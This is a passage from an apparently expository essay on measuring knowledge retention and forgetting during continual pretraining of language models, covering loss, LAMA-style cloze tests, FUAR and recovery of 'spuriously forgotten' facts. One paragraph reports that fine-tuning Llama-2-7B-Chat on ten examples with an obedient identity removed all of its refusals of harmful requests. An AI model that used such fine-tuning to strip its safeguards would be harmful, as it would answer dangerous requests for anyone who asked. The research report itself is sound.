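As a comparison, the team skipped the training and put the revised documents in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. With the right page in the prompt, recall averaged about 60% for the 1B model, against 41% at its best trained checkpoint. For OLMo the figures were 62% and 49%. The documents therefore contained answers that the trained models failed to give. But even with the right page, OLMo reached the 60% threshold for only 42 of the 100 entities. That threshold is close to the best score OLMo can get on this test, so a slight change in the wording of its answers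 could turn an "acquired" entity into a "forgotten" one.

These results may not apply to continual pretraining in general. The LoRA updates changed only two kinds of weight matrix, and training all the weights might store facts more firmly. A hundred entities is a small sample, and the less frequent ones include Michelle Obama and Rafael Nadal, so the study provides little evidence about obscure facts. The perplexity was probably measured on the training articles, since 100 passes would normally raise perplexity on held-out text. If so, the results are weaker evidence against held-out loss, which careful defenders of the measure recommend.

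Ten passes through plain articles can also damage an instruction-tuned model's tendency to answer questions. The 1B model's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, fell from 40% to 24%, which is no better than guessing. Some of the missing recall, especially in the 100-pass run, may be a general failure to answer questions.

Extending ordinary pretraining can also make a model less useful. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that an instruction-tuned OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after pretraining on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

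### Damage that loss on the new text does not show

Two models can have nearly the same perplexity and very different abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained on Basque alone and the other on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. It tests both on multiple-choice questions in Basque and on Copain, a new benchmark for in-context learning, the skill that few-shot prompts rely on. In one Copain task, which requires no Basque, each example is a list of three numbers followed by the largest, and the model has to complete the last example.

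| Model | Basque perplexity | Basque questions (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Trained on Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Trained on Basque alone | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |

With the 13B version, the Basque-only model had slightly lower perplexity than the mixed one (2.79 against 2.82), but scored 7 points lower on the Basque questions and 18 lower on Copain. Mixing in English mattered much less for Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque well before the extra training. Elhady and colleagues think the sudden change of language causes the damage, and found that including English in only the first tenth of training worked about as well as including it throughout.

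These perplexities are for Basque, the new language. Someone using loss to judge retention would have measured it on English, and might well have noticed the problem. The experiment shows that good loss on the new corpus does not guarantee that older abilities are safe, although people commonly assume it does.

The team also found a form of loss that did reveal the damage: the perplexity of the answer labels (A, B, C or D) in the Basque multiple-choice prompts. Without English data, it rose sharply within the first few steps, just as the Copain score dropped almost to zero. The gap in accuracy on the Basque questions became clear only around step 3,000, so loss on the answer labels showed the damage much earlier than accuracy did.

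### Loss and task scores for the same models

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) say in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* that studies of adaptation still usually track either loss or multiple-choice accuracy alone. They found that different measures level off at different times. Thede and colleagues report both kinds of measure for every run, so readers can see how often the two agree.

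The team adapted a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to German and to legal text, and a smaller Qwen3.5 to German only. Some runs mixed in a fixed share of replayed old text. The team's own method fills each training batch by ranking passages from the old and new text against each other. An old passage ranks higher the more its loss has risen above the base model's, and a new one ranks higher the further its loss is above a specialist model's.

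Their first measure of forgetting is the average rise in loss on held-out general text. The second is the average fall in accuracy across four groups of benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages. For both, they count any improvement as zero, so a gain on one source of text or group of benchmarks can't offset forgetting on another.

When the team varied only the share of replay, more replay meant less forgetting on both measures in all five combinations of model and domain. The measures agreed less well across different methods. The table gives some results for Nemotron on legal text. Merging means averaging the weights of the base and adapted models, with the adapted model counting for 60% here.

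| Method | Rise in general loss | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 50% replay | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| The team's own method | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Merging | 0.256 | 3.0 |

The merged model's loss rose ten times as much as that of the model with 50% replay, but its accuracy fell slightly less (3.0 versus 3.6). The team ran each condition once, so the accuracy difference may be noise. Still, anyone relying on loss would have expected the merged model to do far worse on the tasks. One likely reason for the mismatch is that replay trains the model on the same kind of text used to measure loss, so it lowers that loss directly, whether or not it protects the abilities that the benchmarks test.

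The Qwen models' pretraining text isn't public, so the team used Nemotron's for both replay and measurement. On German with the 9B model, the team's method raised loss less than 17% replay did (0.028 against 0.035) but reduced accuracy more (6.1 points against 5.2). The smaller Qwen model showed the same reversal.

Thede and colleagues offer an explanation based on a standard approximation. If training moves the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss on a given body of text changes by about

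g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the slope of the loss at the base model and H is its curvature. On the model's own pretraining text, g is close to zero, because pretraining has already brought the loss near a minimum. Almost any movement then raises the loss, which makes the rise a fair measure of forgetting. On other text g is not zero, and the model can reduce its loss by learning that text. The improvement cancels out some of the forgetting.

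The same problem probably affects models trained on one research field after another. After one pass through the biomedical papers, a model is unlikely to have reached a minimum in its loss on biomedical text. Training on physics papers could then lower that loss by making the model better at predicting scientific prose in general, even as it forgets what particular drugs do.

### Choosing which text and tokens to score

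Defenders of loss can accept most of these findings and reply that the mistake is averaging loss over all tokens and sources. Researchers could leave out newlines and punctuation, report each source of text separately, or score only the words that carry a fact. The answer-label result from Elhady and colleagues supports this reply. Yıldız now prefers a similar approach, which measures how highly a model ranks the right domain term.

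I think the reply is largely correct, but measuring loss only on selected terms loses some of the metric's advantages. Somebody has to decide which terms matter, so the measure depends on assumptions about what the model will be used for. It is also noisier because it averages over fewer tokens.

A targeted loss also tests a fact only in the sentence the researcher chose, and a model can fail with other wordings, as Jang and colleagues' statement-only model did. Low loss on the right word is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact, provided the context doesn't reveal the answer, but weak evidence that a user could retrieve it.

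High loss is harder to interpret. After training on physics, the model may have lost the fact about dravitol, or it may only have become worse at predicting the style of biomedical writing. Putting a page of unrelated biomedical prose before the sentence could help distinguish these cases, since it would give the model examples of the style without supplying the fact.

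## The case for testing individual facts

Measuring loss on one well-chosen word is close to asking the model about a fact. Researchers who take the third view of retention ask the model directly, using the same wording before and after the later training, and do no other training in between.

For the invented drug, a tester would give the model "Dravitol blocks the enzyme ___" once after training on the biomedical papers and again after training on the physics papers. Unlike a ChemProt passage, this sentence omits the answer, so the model must produce it from its weights. The test involves no fine-tuning, so the model can't relearn the fact beforehand. The tester can also see which facts are missing, which an average loss doesn't show.

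Testing individual facts measures whether a model can recall a fact when given one particular prompt. Defenders of this approach can reply that people who ask a model questions mostly care about that.

### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) gave the method its standard form, a collection of cloze sentences called LAMA. Most of its facts are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A template for each relation turns the triple into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". By the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly, which means ranking the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

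T-REx, the largest part of LAMA, has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these facts without fine-tuning.

Some of those hits may need no knowledge of the subject. If many people in a test set speak French, "French" is a good guess for anyone's native language. Petroni and colleagues measured the effect of such guessing by always giving the most common answer for each relation, which scored 22.0% overall. On relations that pair one subject with one object, such as countries and their capitals, guessing scored 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%. On relations where subjects and objects can each have several partners, guessing scored 22.0% and BERT-large only 24.3%.

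Guessing can make a test overstate or understate how much a model has retained. A model that has forgotten every individual's native language may keep much of its score by still answering "French". Training on other text could also shift a model's most common guess to "English", which would lower the score even if the model had forgotten nothing about any person. Comparing each relation's score with its guessing rate, before and after training, would help detect both problems.

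A model can also pick up cues from the sentence itself. For example, "Hamburg Airport is named after ___" contains its own answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) negated LAMA sentences and also added misleading words to them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped steeply after such changes.

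Counting only the top-ranked answer also makes results for single facts unstable. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave "Rome" a slightly higher probability than the correct answer, "Florence". A tiny change in the weights could reverse that order. Across all of T-REx, the correct word was among the top ten about 60% of the time, and many correct answers therefore rank just below first.

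### Facts that should stay and facts that should change

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) adapted LAMA to continual pretraining. (This is a different Jang from the one who trained models on invented capitals.) A model that learns from recent news shouldn't keep all its old answers, so the team wrote separate sets of cloze sentences for facts that should stay the same, facts that should change and facts that are new.

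InvariantLAMA is a set of 17,474 items for testing unchanging facts. The items cover 28 T-REx relations picked by hand, such as birthplace, and exclude sentences in which the subject gives away the answer.

The other two sets took far more work to build. The team collected news articles from May 2020 to April 2021 and generated questions from them automatically. A paid worker chose a question about something recent and rewrote it as a cloze sentence. An annotator then searched for the answer in C4, a web crawl from April 2019 that the model had trained on. If C4 contained a different answer, the item went into UpdatedLAMA, which covers changes such as Boris Johnson replacing Theresa May as prime minister. If C4 contained no answer, the item went into NewLAMA, which includes facts such as how much Tesla invested in bitcoin. If C4 contained the same answer, the annotator discarded the item.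 The final sets have 924 updated facts and 797 new ones.

These checks were careful, but the annotators did not search Wikipedia as of May 2020, which the model had also trained on, so some of the "new" facts may already have been in its training data. Some items are also odd, such as one in which the governor of New York changes from Martin Van Buren, who held the office in 1829, to Andrew Cuomo, who was already governor when C4 was collected.

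The model was T5, which has 737 million parameters and fills gaps in text. The team trained it on 221,779 news articles, about 168 million tokens, in four passes. During this training they hid names and dates for the model to fill in. The cloze test had nearly the same format, so the team could test T5 zero-shot. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the listed one.

| Training on news | Unchanging facts | Updated facts | New facts |
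|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| Plain | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 |
| Replay | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 |
| Two adapters | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 |
| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 |

Plain training cut the model's score on unchanging facts by nearly half. LoRA, adapters and the modular method all froze T5's encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, and added new trainable parts beside it: small matrices for LoRA, extra layers for adapters, and a second, smaller encoder for the modular method. All three still trained the decoder, which writes the answer. They kept more old facts than plain training did and also learned more updated ones.

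The replay method mixed old Wikipedia text into the news, in a proportion that shrank during training. It barely reduced forgetting, and the model learned fewer updates. This result may not hold for other models. When the team repeated the experiment with GPT-2, replay preserved old facts best, though they briefly fine-tuned GPT-2 before the test.

The size of the loss also depended on the training recipe. In a smaller experiment with a tenth of the articles and eight passes, plain training at the usual learning rate left 11.19% of the unchanging facts correct. A rate a hundred times lower left 19.15% correct, but the model learned fewer new facts. More passes over less text also did more damage than the main experiment, in a fifth as many steps. The fall from 24.17% to 12.89% in the main experiment therefore can't be attributed solely to learning a year's news.

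Some of the measured forgetting may be an artifact of scoring that accepts only one correct answer. One sentence in the set reads "AIM alliance consists of ___" and lists "Apple" as the answer, though IBM and Motorola also belonged to the alliance. Petroni and colleagues dealt with this in LAMA by removing the other valid answers before ranking the candidates. T5 generates its answer as free text, so fair scoring would require a list of every correct answer. During plain training, T5's answer for the capital of the Roman Empire changed from Rome to Constantinople, which was also the capital for a long time, but exact matching counts the change as a lost fact. Other changes were clearly for the worse. The same model first gave French as the native language of the actress Yvonne Monlaur, and later gave Khmer.

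### Putting a ratio on losses and gains

Jang and colleagues combined the three scores into one number, FUAR, which stands for "forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio". For a single round of training it is

FUAR = F / (U + A),

where F is the fall in the score on unchanging facts, and U and A are the rises on updated and new facts. If a score moves the other way, the formula counts the change as zero. If neither updated nor new facts improve, the result is "no gain". For plain training the calculation is

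(24.17 − 12.89) / [(10.17 − 1.62) + (3.77 − 1.88)] = 11.28 / 10.44 = 1.08.

The team interprets a value of 1 as the model forgetting one old fact for each one it gains, which would be true only if all three sets were the same size. Plain training lost 11.28% of 17,474 unchanging facts, or about 1,970 correct answers. It gained 8.55% of 924 updated facts, which is 79, and 1.89% of 797 new facts, which is 15. The model therefore lost roughly 21 correct answers for each one it gained.

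Adding percentages from separate sets also makes FUAR depend on how the facts are grouped. If the team had put the updated and new facts into one set of 1,721 items, the same 94 gains would have raised the set's score by 5.5 points, and FUAR would have been 2.1 instead of 1.08 for the same model.

| Method | FUAR | Answers lost | Answers gained | Lost per gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 1,970 | 94 | 21 |
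| Replay | 1.74 | 1,790 | 53 | 34 |
| LoRA | 0.55 | 1,330 | 124 | 11 |
| Two adapters | 0.33 | 800 | 124 | 6.4 |
| Modular | 0.28 | 680 | 124 | 5.5 |

The methods rank in the same order either way, so FUAR can still be used to rank them on these sets. But it can't be read as the ratio of facts lost to facts gained. The modular model's FUAR of 0.28 suggests that it gained more than three facts for each one it lost, but on these questions it lost more than five for each one it gained.

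The ratio by count isn't the true exchange rate either. Thousands of unchanging facts were easy to get from Wikidata, while an annotator had to search C4 for each of the others, so the sizes of the sets mostly reflect how much work the questions took to make. Calculating the true rate would require an estimate of how many facts of each kind the old and new texts contain.

The choice of test set affects FUAR even when the formula stays fixed. In an appendix, Jang and colleagues give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and report a FUAR of 0.68 for plain training. Their scores produce that figure only if an easier set of 11,177 new facts replaces NewLAMA. With NewLAMA, the FUAR is 0.99. NewLAMA is also so small that slight differences in score mean little. The adapters lead the modular version by 5.03% to 4.65%, a difference of three questions.

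### Following facts through monthly updates

A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether damage builds up over repeated updates. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022), a second benchmark from much the same team, addressed this by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from August to December 2021. The team trained GPT-2 Large month by month on only the text that had changed, about 350 million tokens a month. For testing, they compared Wikidata copies from the same months and sorted facts into changed and unchanged, with about 7,000 unchanged facts and between 1,358 and 1,982 changed ones per update.

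However, they measured perplexity on a phrase made by joining each fact's subject, relation and object, and didn't check whether the model gave the right answer. The table shows the perplexity for unchanged facts (lower is better).

| Update (2021) | No monthly training | Plain training on changes | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to September | 386 | 409 | 340 |
| September to October | 357 | 410 | 327 |
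| October to November | 351 | 465 | 325 |
| November to December | 357 | 392 | 334 |

The team concludes that plain training did more damage with each update. The perplexity of the model trained this way was 6% above the untrained model's after the first update, then 15%, 33% and 10% above it after the next three. The rise over the first three updates fits that conclusion, but the fall after the fourth doesn't. The test facts also differ from month to month, which may explain some of the variation.

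These perplexities are all very high because, as the team points out, the phrases aren't natural sentences. Adapters brought perplexity on unchanged facts below the original model's, which might mean that the model recalled them better or that it had got used to that kind of phrase. So although TemporalWiki tests chosen facts, its scores, like loss, may improve without better recall. A fact labelled "changed" may also be an old one that a Wikidata editor has added for the first time. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) extends the same split between changed and unchanged facts to a decade of Wikipedia and also uses perplexity, measured on proper nouns.

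*Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) presents EvolvingQA, a question-answering benchmark that used GPT-3.5 to write questions from changes to Wikipedia between March and August 2023. The same 49,504 questions about unchanged text test retention every month. Each question about an edited fact has an outdated and an updated answer, so a scorer can distinguish a model that has kept the old answer from one that gives some other wrong answer.

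After six updates, plain training had cut exact answers on the unchanged questions from 5.17% to 3.11%, while training with adapters had cut them to 4.45%. On edited facts, the plainly trained model gave the outdated answer 2.10% of the time and the updated one 2.05%. Kim and colleagues conclude that models fail to replace old knowledge, but these rates are too low to be strong evidence. The original model, which had never trained on the edits, gave the "updated" answer 2.33% of the time. Some questions were easy to guess, such as the name of the railway station in Niimi (Niimi station). In the last month, a system that looked up the relevant text gave the updated answer 21.33% of the time and the outdated one 4.28%. Many of the questions were therefore answerable.

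EvolvingQA also breaks the rule against training in between, because the team fine-tuned the model on 80,000 other question-answer pairs before each test to teach it the format.

A deeper difficulty with treating an outdated answer as a failure is that the old fact is still true of its own time. A model that learns of a new prime minister should still be able to say who held the office in 2018, and a question without a date leaves the time unclear. This complicates Kim and colleagues' view that the score for outdated answers should ideally be close to zero. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites another 2026 study that tested four base models on changes of office-holder. In 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, the models favoured the earlier holder although the later one was recoverable. Adding one line with the date restored the later holder in 61% to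 81% of those cases, so in most of them the model had learned the update and the question only lacked a date.

Recent benchmarks follow more updates, and some control better for guessing. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) uses 4,739 changes from Wikidata, up to 200 for each month from January 2024 to December 2025. After each month's training, the model chooses between the right answer and wrong answers that fit the same relation, so knowing that the answer must be a football club doesn't help. Each fact appears once in the wording used for training and once in a paraphrase the model has not seen. A separate set of unchanged facts, which the model never trains on, shows whether training damages other knowledge.

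Choi compared replaying every earlier fact each month with a two-level method, which replays the full history only every six months and makes small updates in between. All the methods in the table use LoRA, which adds more weights at higher ranks. The figures are percentages correct for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over the 24 months.

| Method | Learned facts, training wording | Learned facts, new wording | Unchanged facts |
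|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly replay, rank 8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Monthly replay, rank 72 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 68.2 |
| Two-level method | 88.5 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

Raising the rank made replay much better at keeping the facts it had trained on, but worse on the facts it hadn't. A benchmark that left out the untrained facts would not have shown this decline. The month of the test also changed which method appeared to retain more. In month 23, replay at rank 8 led the two-level method by 4.9 points. One month later, the two-level method had just gone through its full history again and led by 13.1 points.

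Choi trained on short records of facts, not on raw articles, so the experiment is more useful as an example of test design than as a measure of how much models forget during ordinary continual pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) points out that benchmarks seldom update the same fact several times, so they give little evidence about whether a model can track a fact as it changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026 and, like Choi, sets aside stable facts to detect forgetting.

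Recent evidence on training with raw web text is more encouraging than the 2021 results. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Scores on events from before the cutoff rose for five of the six models. The team attributes this mainly to the fact that the new data repeated much of the old, since 60% to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls. Developers who update models from the web can expect the same benefit, but a group moving from biomedical papers to physics papers can't, because its new text repeats little of the old.

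### Which facts, and in which words

Any set of questions covers only a small part of what a model has learned. Place names make up 54% of the answers in InvariantLAMA, and the set has no section on drugs or proteins. Researchers studying a specialised field have to create their own questions, perhaps from the field's papers.

A larger test set doesn't help much if it leaves out the kind of fact that was damaged. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further training of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on 5,324 facts that had changed over the years, such as who coached a team. The training replayed earlier answers along with recent ones. Accuracy on past years rose from 40% to 99% for the replayed facts. For facts of the same kind that were not replayed, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year answers it had originally got right. Accuracy did not drop on facts from an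 unrelated collection. A tester could therefore conclude that the training had improved old knowledge, damaged it or left it unchanged, depending on which group of facts they sampled.

Recall is also a limited test of whether a model knows a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on twenty facts one after another, then tested the first nineteen with direct questions, paraphrases, questions that applied the fact and questions that combined it with other information. Training on varied examples of each fact helped a great deal, but strict accuracy on the earlier facts stayed below 50%.

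Wording is the hardest problem for this view. Petroni and colleagues accept that a different template can raise or lower a score, so they argue that LAMA gives a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains. They compare this to querying a database, where someone who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the relation is stored as "works-for". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) also treats such scores as a lower bound and notes that researchers raised BERT's scores significantly by trying various prompts.

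A lower bound on what a model knows is useful for describing one checkpoint, but measuring retention means comparing two, and the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the change in knowledge. Suppose a model can produce the same 60% of facts before and after training on news, given a suitable prompt for each fact. A single template might elicit 24% before and 13% after. Both figures are valid lower bounds, but the score falls by 11 percentage points even though the model has lost none of the facts. The score can also rise while the model loses facts, if training makes the template more familiar.

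Asking for each fact in several wordings, none of them used in training, reduces this risk. If a model used to answer correctly in every wording and now fails in all of them, the fact has probably become much harder to retrieve. If it now fails in only one, the loss may be confined to that wording. The gap between wordings can be large. In Choi's experiment, the Qwen model with replay at rank 8 got 81.8% of its learned facts right in the training wording and 66.9% in the paraphrase. Gekhman and colleagues' study of models' internal states suggests that even a fact that fails in every wording may still be in the weights.

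## The case that much apparent forgetting is lost access

Even with a direct question, lost access can look like erasure, because a wrong answer shows only that one prompt failed to elicit the fact. Researchers who take the fourth view of retention therefore try to recover a fact before counting it as lost.

In 1966 the psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone drew the same distinction between whether a memory is stored (availability) and whether it can be retrieved (accessibility). Most people have recalled a name only after hearing its first letter. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. The models often failed to answer reversed questions, but when the answer appeared in a list, they picked it out as readily as they did for direct questions.

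Hints can give away the answer. If a tester retrains the model on the sentence about dravitol and the model then answers correctly, it may have learned the fact again. Recovering the fact is good evidence that it was still stored only if the same treatment would fail on a model that had never learned it.

### Changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) gave early evidence for this view in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They propose that a model has to infer from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data while leaving older abilities in place. They supported this by showing that lost abilities returned when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data.

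Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for direct evidence in larger models and ordinary language tasks. They fine-tuned several models on a series of tasks, then retested them on the earlier ones. One failure closely fits the account of Kotha and colleagues. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, the model output "Health and Wellness", a label from a topic-sorting task it had learned later.

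For each task, the team took 100 items that a model had answered correctly before the later training and got wrong afterwards. They then ran an automated search for a meaningless string of tokens to add to each instruction. With the right string, the models answered over 90% of these items correctly, and Mistral-7B answered all of its items correctly on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

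These recoveries are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search chose a separate string for each item, picking the one that best pushed the model towards the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation. MNLI has only three possible answers, so a powerful enough search might force the right one out of a model that could no longer do the task. Searching for strings that produce a wrong answer would be a useful check. If that search succeeded as often, the recovery rate would be little evidence of what the model had kept.

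The team also tried giving the models the first part of a correct explanation. Llama2-13B needed 40% of the explanation to return to its earlier level on MNLI, and the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, needed 80% to recover steadily. The team checked for leakage and found that anything beyond the first 20% can give away information about the answer.

### A collapse in the first 150 steps

Facts about invented people allow a stricter test, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from anyone else's. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, generated 200,000 such people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about people from that group. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about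 20,000 people who had not appeared in earlier training.

Accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps. The team doubted that so little training could erase so many facts, so at each checkpoint they fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. The copy made at the end of training on the new people still answered 96% of the test questions correctly.

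The brief retraining can't have supplied those answers, because it didn't include the people in the test. Guessing wouldn't have helped much either, since most attributes had at least 100 possible values. So the facts must have remained in the weights.

The team concluded that the model had lost "task alignment", by which they mean the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task. They also gave a formal definition of spurious forgetting. Let M be the model after it learns task A, and let M′ be the same model after further training on task B. First, the loss on A must have risen sharply:

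E[loss of M′ on A] ≫ E[loss of M on A].

Second, there must be some way of turning M′ into a model M″ that has fully recovered:

E[loss of M″ on A] = E[loss of M on A].

The recovery data must contain no knowledge from A or B. Without that restriction, almost any forgetting would count as lost access, because one could teach A to the model again. The 96% result is slightly short of the full recovery that a strict reading requires, so a few facts may really have been lost.

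Zheng and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to the layers nearest the input. They kept those layers fixed while the model learned about the new people, and compared this with other ways of protecting old knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training on the new people | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Best existing method without old data | 22.6 | 99.4 |
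| Seven layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing recovered more than a third of the lost accuracy without using any old data. But even replaying half of the old data left accuracy well below the 96% that the unprotected model reached after brief retraining.

Freezing layers works less well when a model has a lot to learn. The team also taught Pythia-410M new concepts in ten stages. Freezing two layers after the first stage raised its final accuracy from 36.0% to 42.2%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 30.3%. A corpus of physics papers contains many new facts, so freezing many layers would probably make continual pretraining less effective.

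A similar pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a widely used model, though with a behaviour instead of facts. The model refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of lost access than the biography results, since ten refusals might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

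### Recall that returns without replay

In the biography experiment, the model had to retrain on people from its earlier training data before its other old facts came back. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which old facts return while the model trains only on new ones.

They also used invented people, but split the possible values of every attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A had values from the first half, and the 2,000 in set B had values from the second. A small transformer learned both sets perfectly.

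The team then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, with no replay of the old ones. In one run, the new people (set C) had values from both halves, while in the other (set B′) they had values only from the half that B used.

Training on C slowly reduced recall of both old sets. Training on B′ barely affected B at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, when the model had learned only around 40% of the new facts. As it learned the rest, recall of A partly recovered, although no one from A had reappeared. Recall of A then declined again, more slowly, and was at 29% after 1,200 steps. Palit and colleagues call the three phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

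A repeat of the experiment used a transformer with feedforward layers, which ordinary language models have but the first transformer lacked. Recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

I consider the recovery phase the clearest evidence for this view because the tester adds no hints or old examples and doesn't change the weights, so the recovered answers can only come from knowledge that survived the collapse. A single checkpoint can therefore be misleading. At the bottom of the collapse, the first model would appear to have lost 88% of set A, but a checkpoint saved later, after more training on new facts, could show a smaller loss.

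At the lowest point of the collapse, the first model's answers mostly no longer came from A's half of the values, but for 86% of the A facts the model still ranked the correct answer above every other value in that half.

For example, suppose that a person in set A comes from Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 5, Denver (also in A's half) 3 and Lyon (in B's half) 1. If training on B′ adds 6 points to every city in B's half, Lyon rises to 7 and the model answers incorrectly. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the 6 points makes Boston the top answer again.

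### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain what adds those points, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model that they could analyse mathematically. It links each fact's key, which stands for the subject of the question, to a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to that fact, and α determines how much the keys have in common. In the transformer, for example, all questions about hometowns have similar wording, so their keys overlap.

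The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to get a hidden state, hᵢ = Wkᵢ, which is its internal representation of the fact. It then normalises the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

When the model learns a new fact, W changes, and this also moves the hidden states of old facts. How far an old state moves depends on how much its key overlaps with the new one. The random parts of two keys are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. Averaging over all the new facts gives

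dh/dt ≈ −α δ,

where h is the hidden state of any old fact, and δ is the average slope of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed.

That average is large when the errors on the new facts point in the same direction. In the B′ run, every correct answer is in one half, but the model at first spreads its guesses over both, so all the errors push its guesses towards that half. In the C run, the correct answers come from both halves, so the pushes largely cancel out and there is no collapse.

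The shared push also acts much faster than the model learns individual facts. With n new facts, each fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of 1/n, while the part common to all the errors has a weight of α. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the shared push had 64 times the weight.

The recovery depends on normalisation. Rescaling gives the hidden state a fixed length, so when the part shared across facts grows, the part that identifies each fact shrinks. This helps at first, because the identifying parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the larger shared part interferes with the correct answers. Training then reduces it for both old and new facts.

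If s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the identifying part, the team's approximation is

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σp − sq) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The quantity p measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current guesses, and q measures the same for the identifying parts. At first p is positive and q is negative, so the shift grows. Later p falls to about zero and q becomes positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation the equation is ds/dt = αp, which has no term to shrink the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

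Erosion has a different cause. The random parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact also moves each old one a little in a direction of its own. These small movements add up because nothing reverses them. When the simple model got an A fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a random new fact.

The team tested this explanation in the transformer. For each attribute, they averaged the change in answer scores across all the facts in A, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the version with feedforward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. The correction can't have supplied the answers, because an average over 2,000 people contains almost no information about where any one of them comes from.

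Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift may be one form of the lost task alignment in Zheng and colleagues' earlier biography experiment. But it probably doesn't explain all of the collapse there, because the new people in that experiment had values from the same lists as the old ones. That makes them more like set C, and training on C caused only a slow decline.

### Restoring facts in a pretrained model

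The team then looked for the same effect in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages, or about real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, no new answer began with the same token as an old one.

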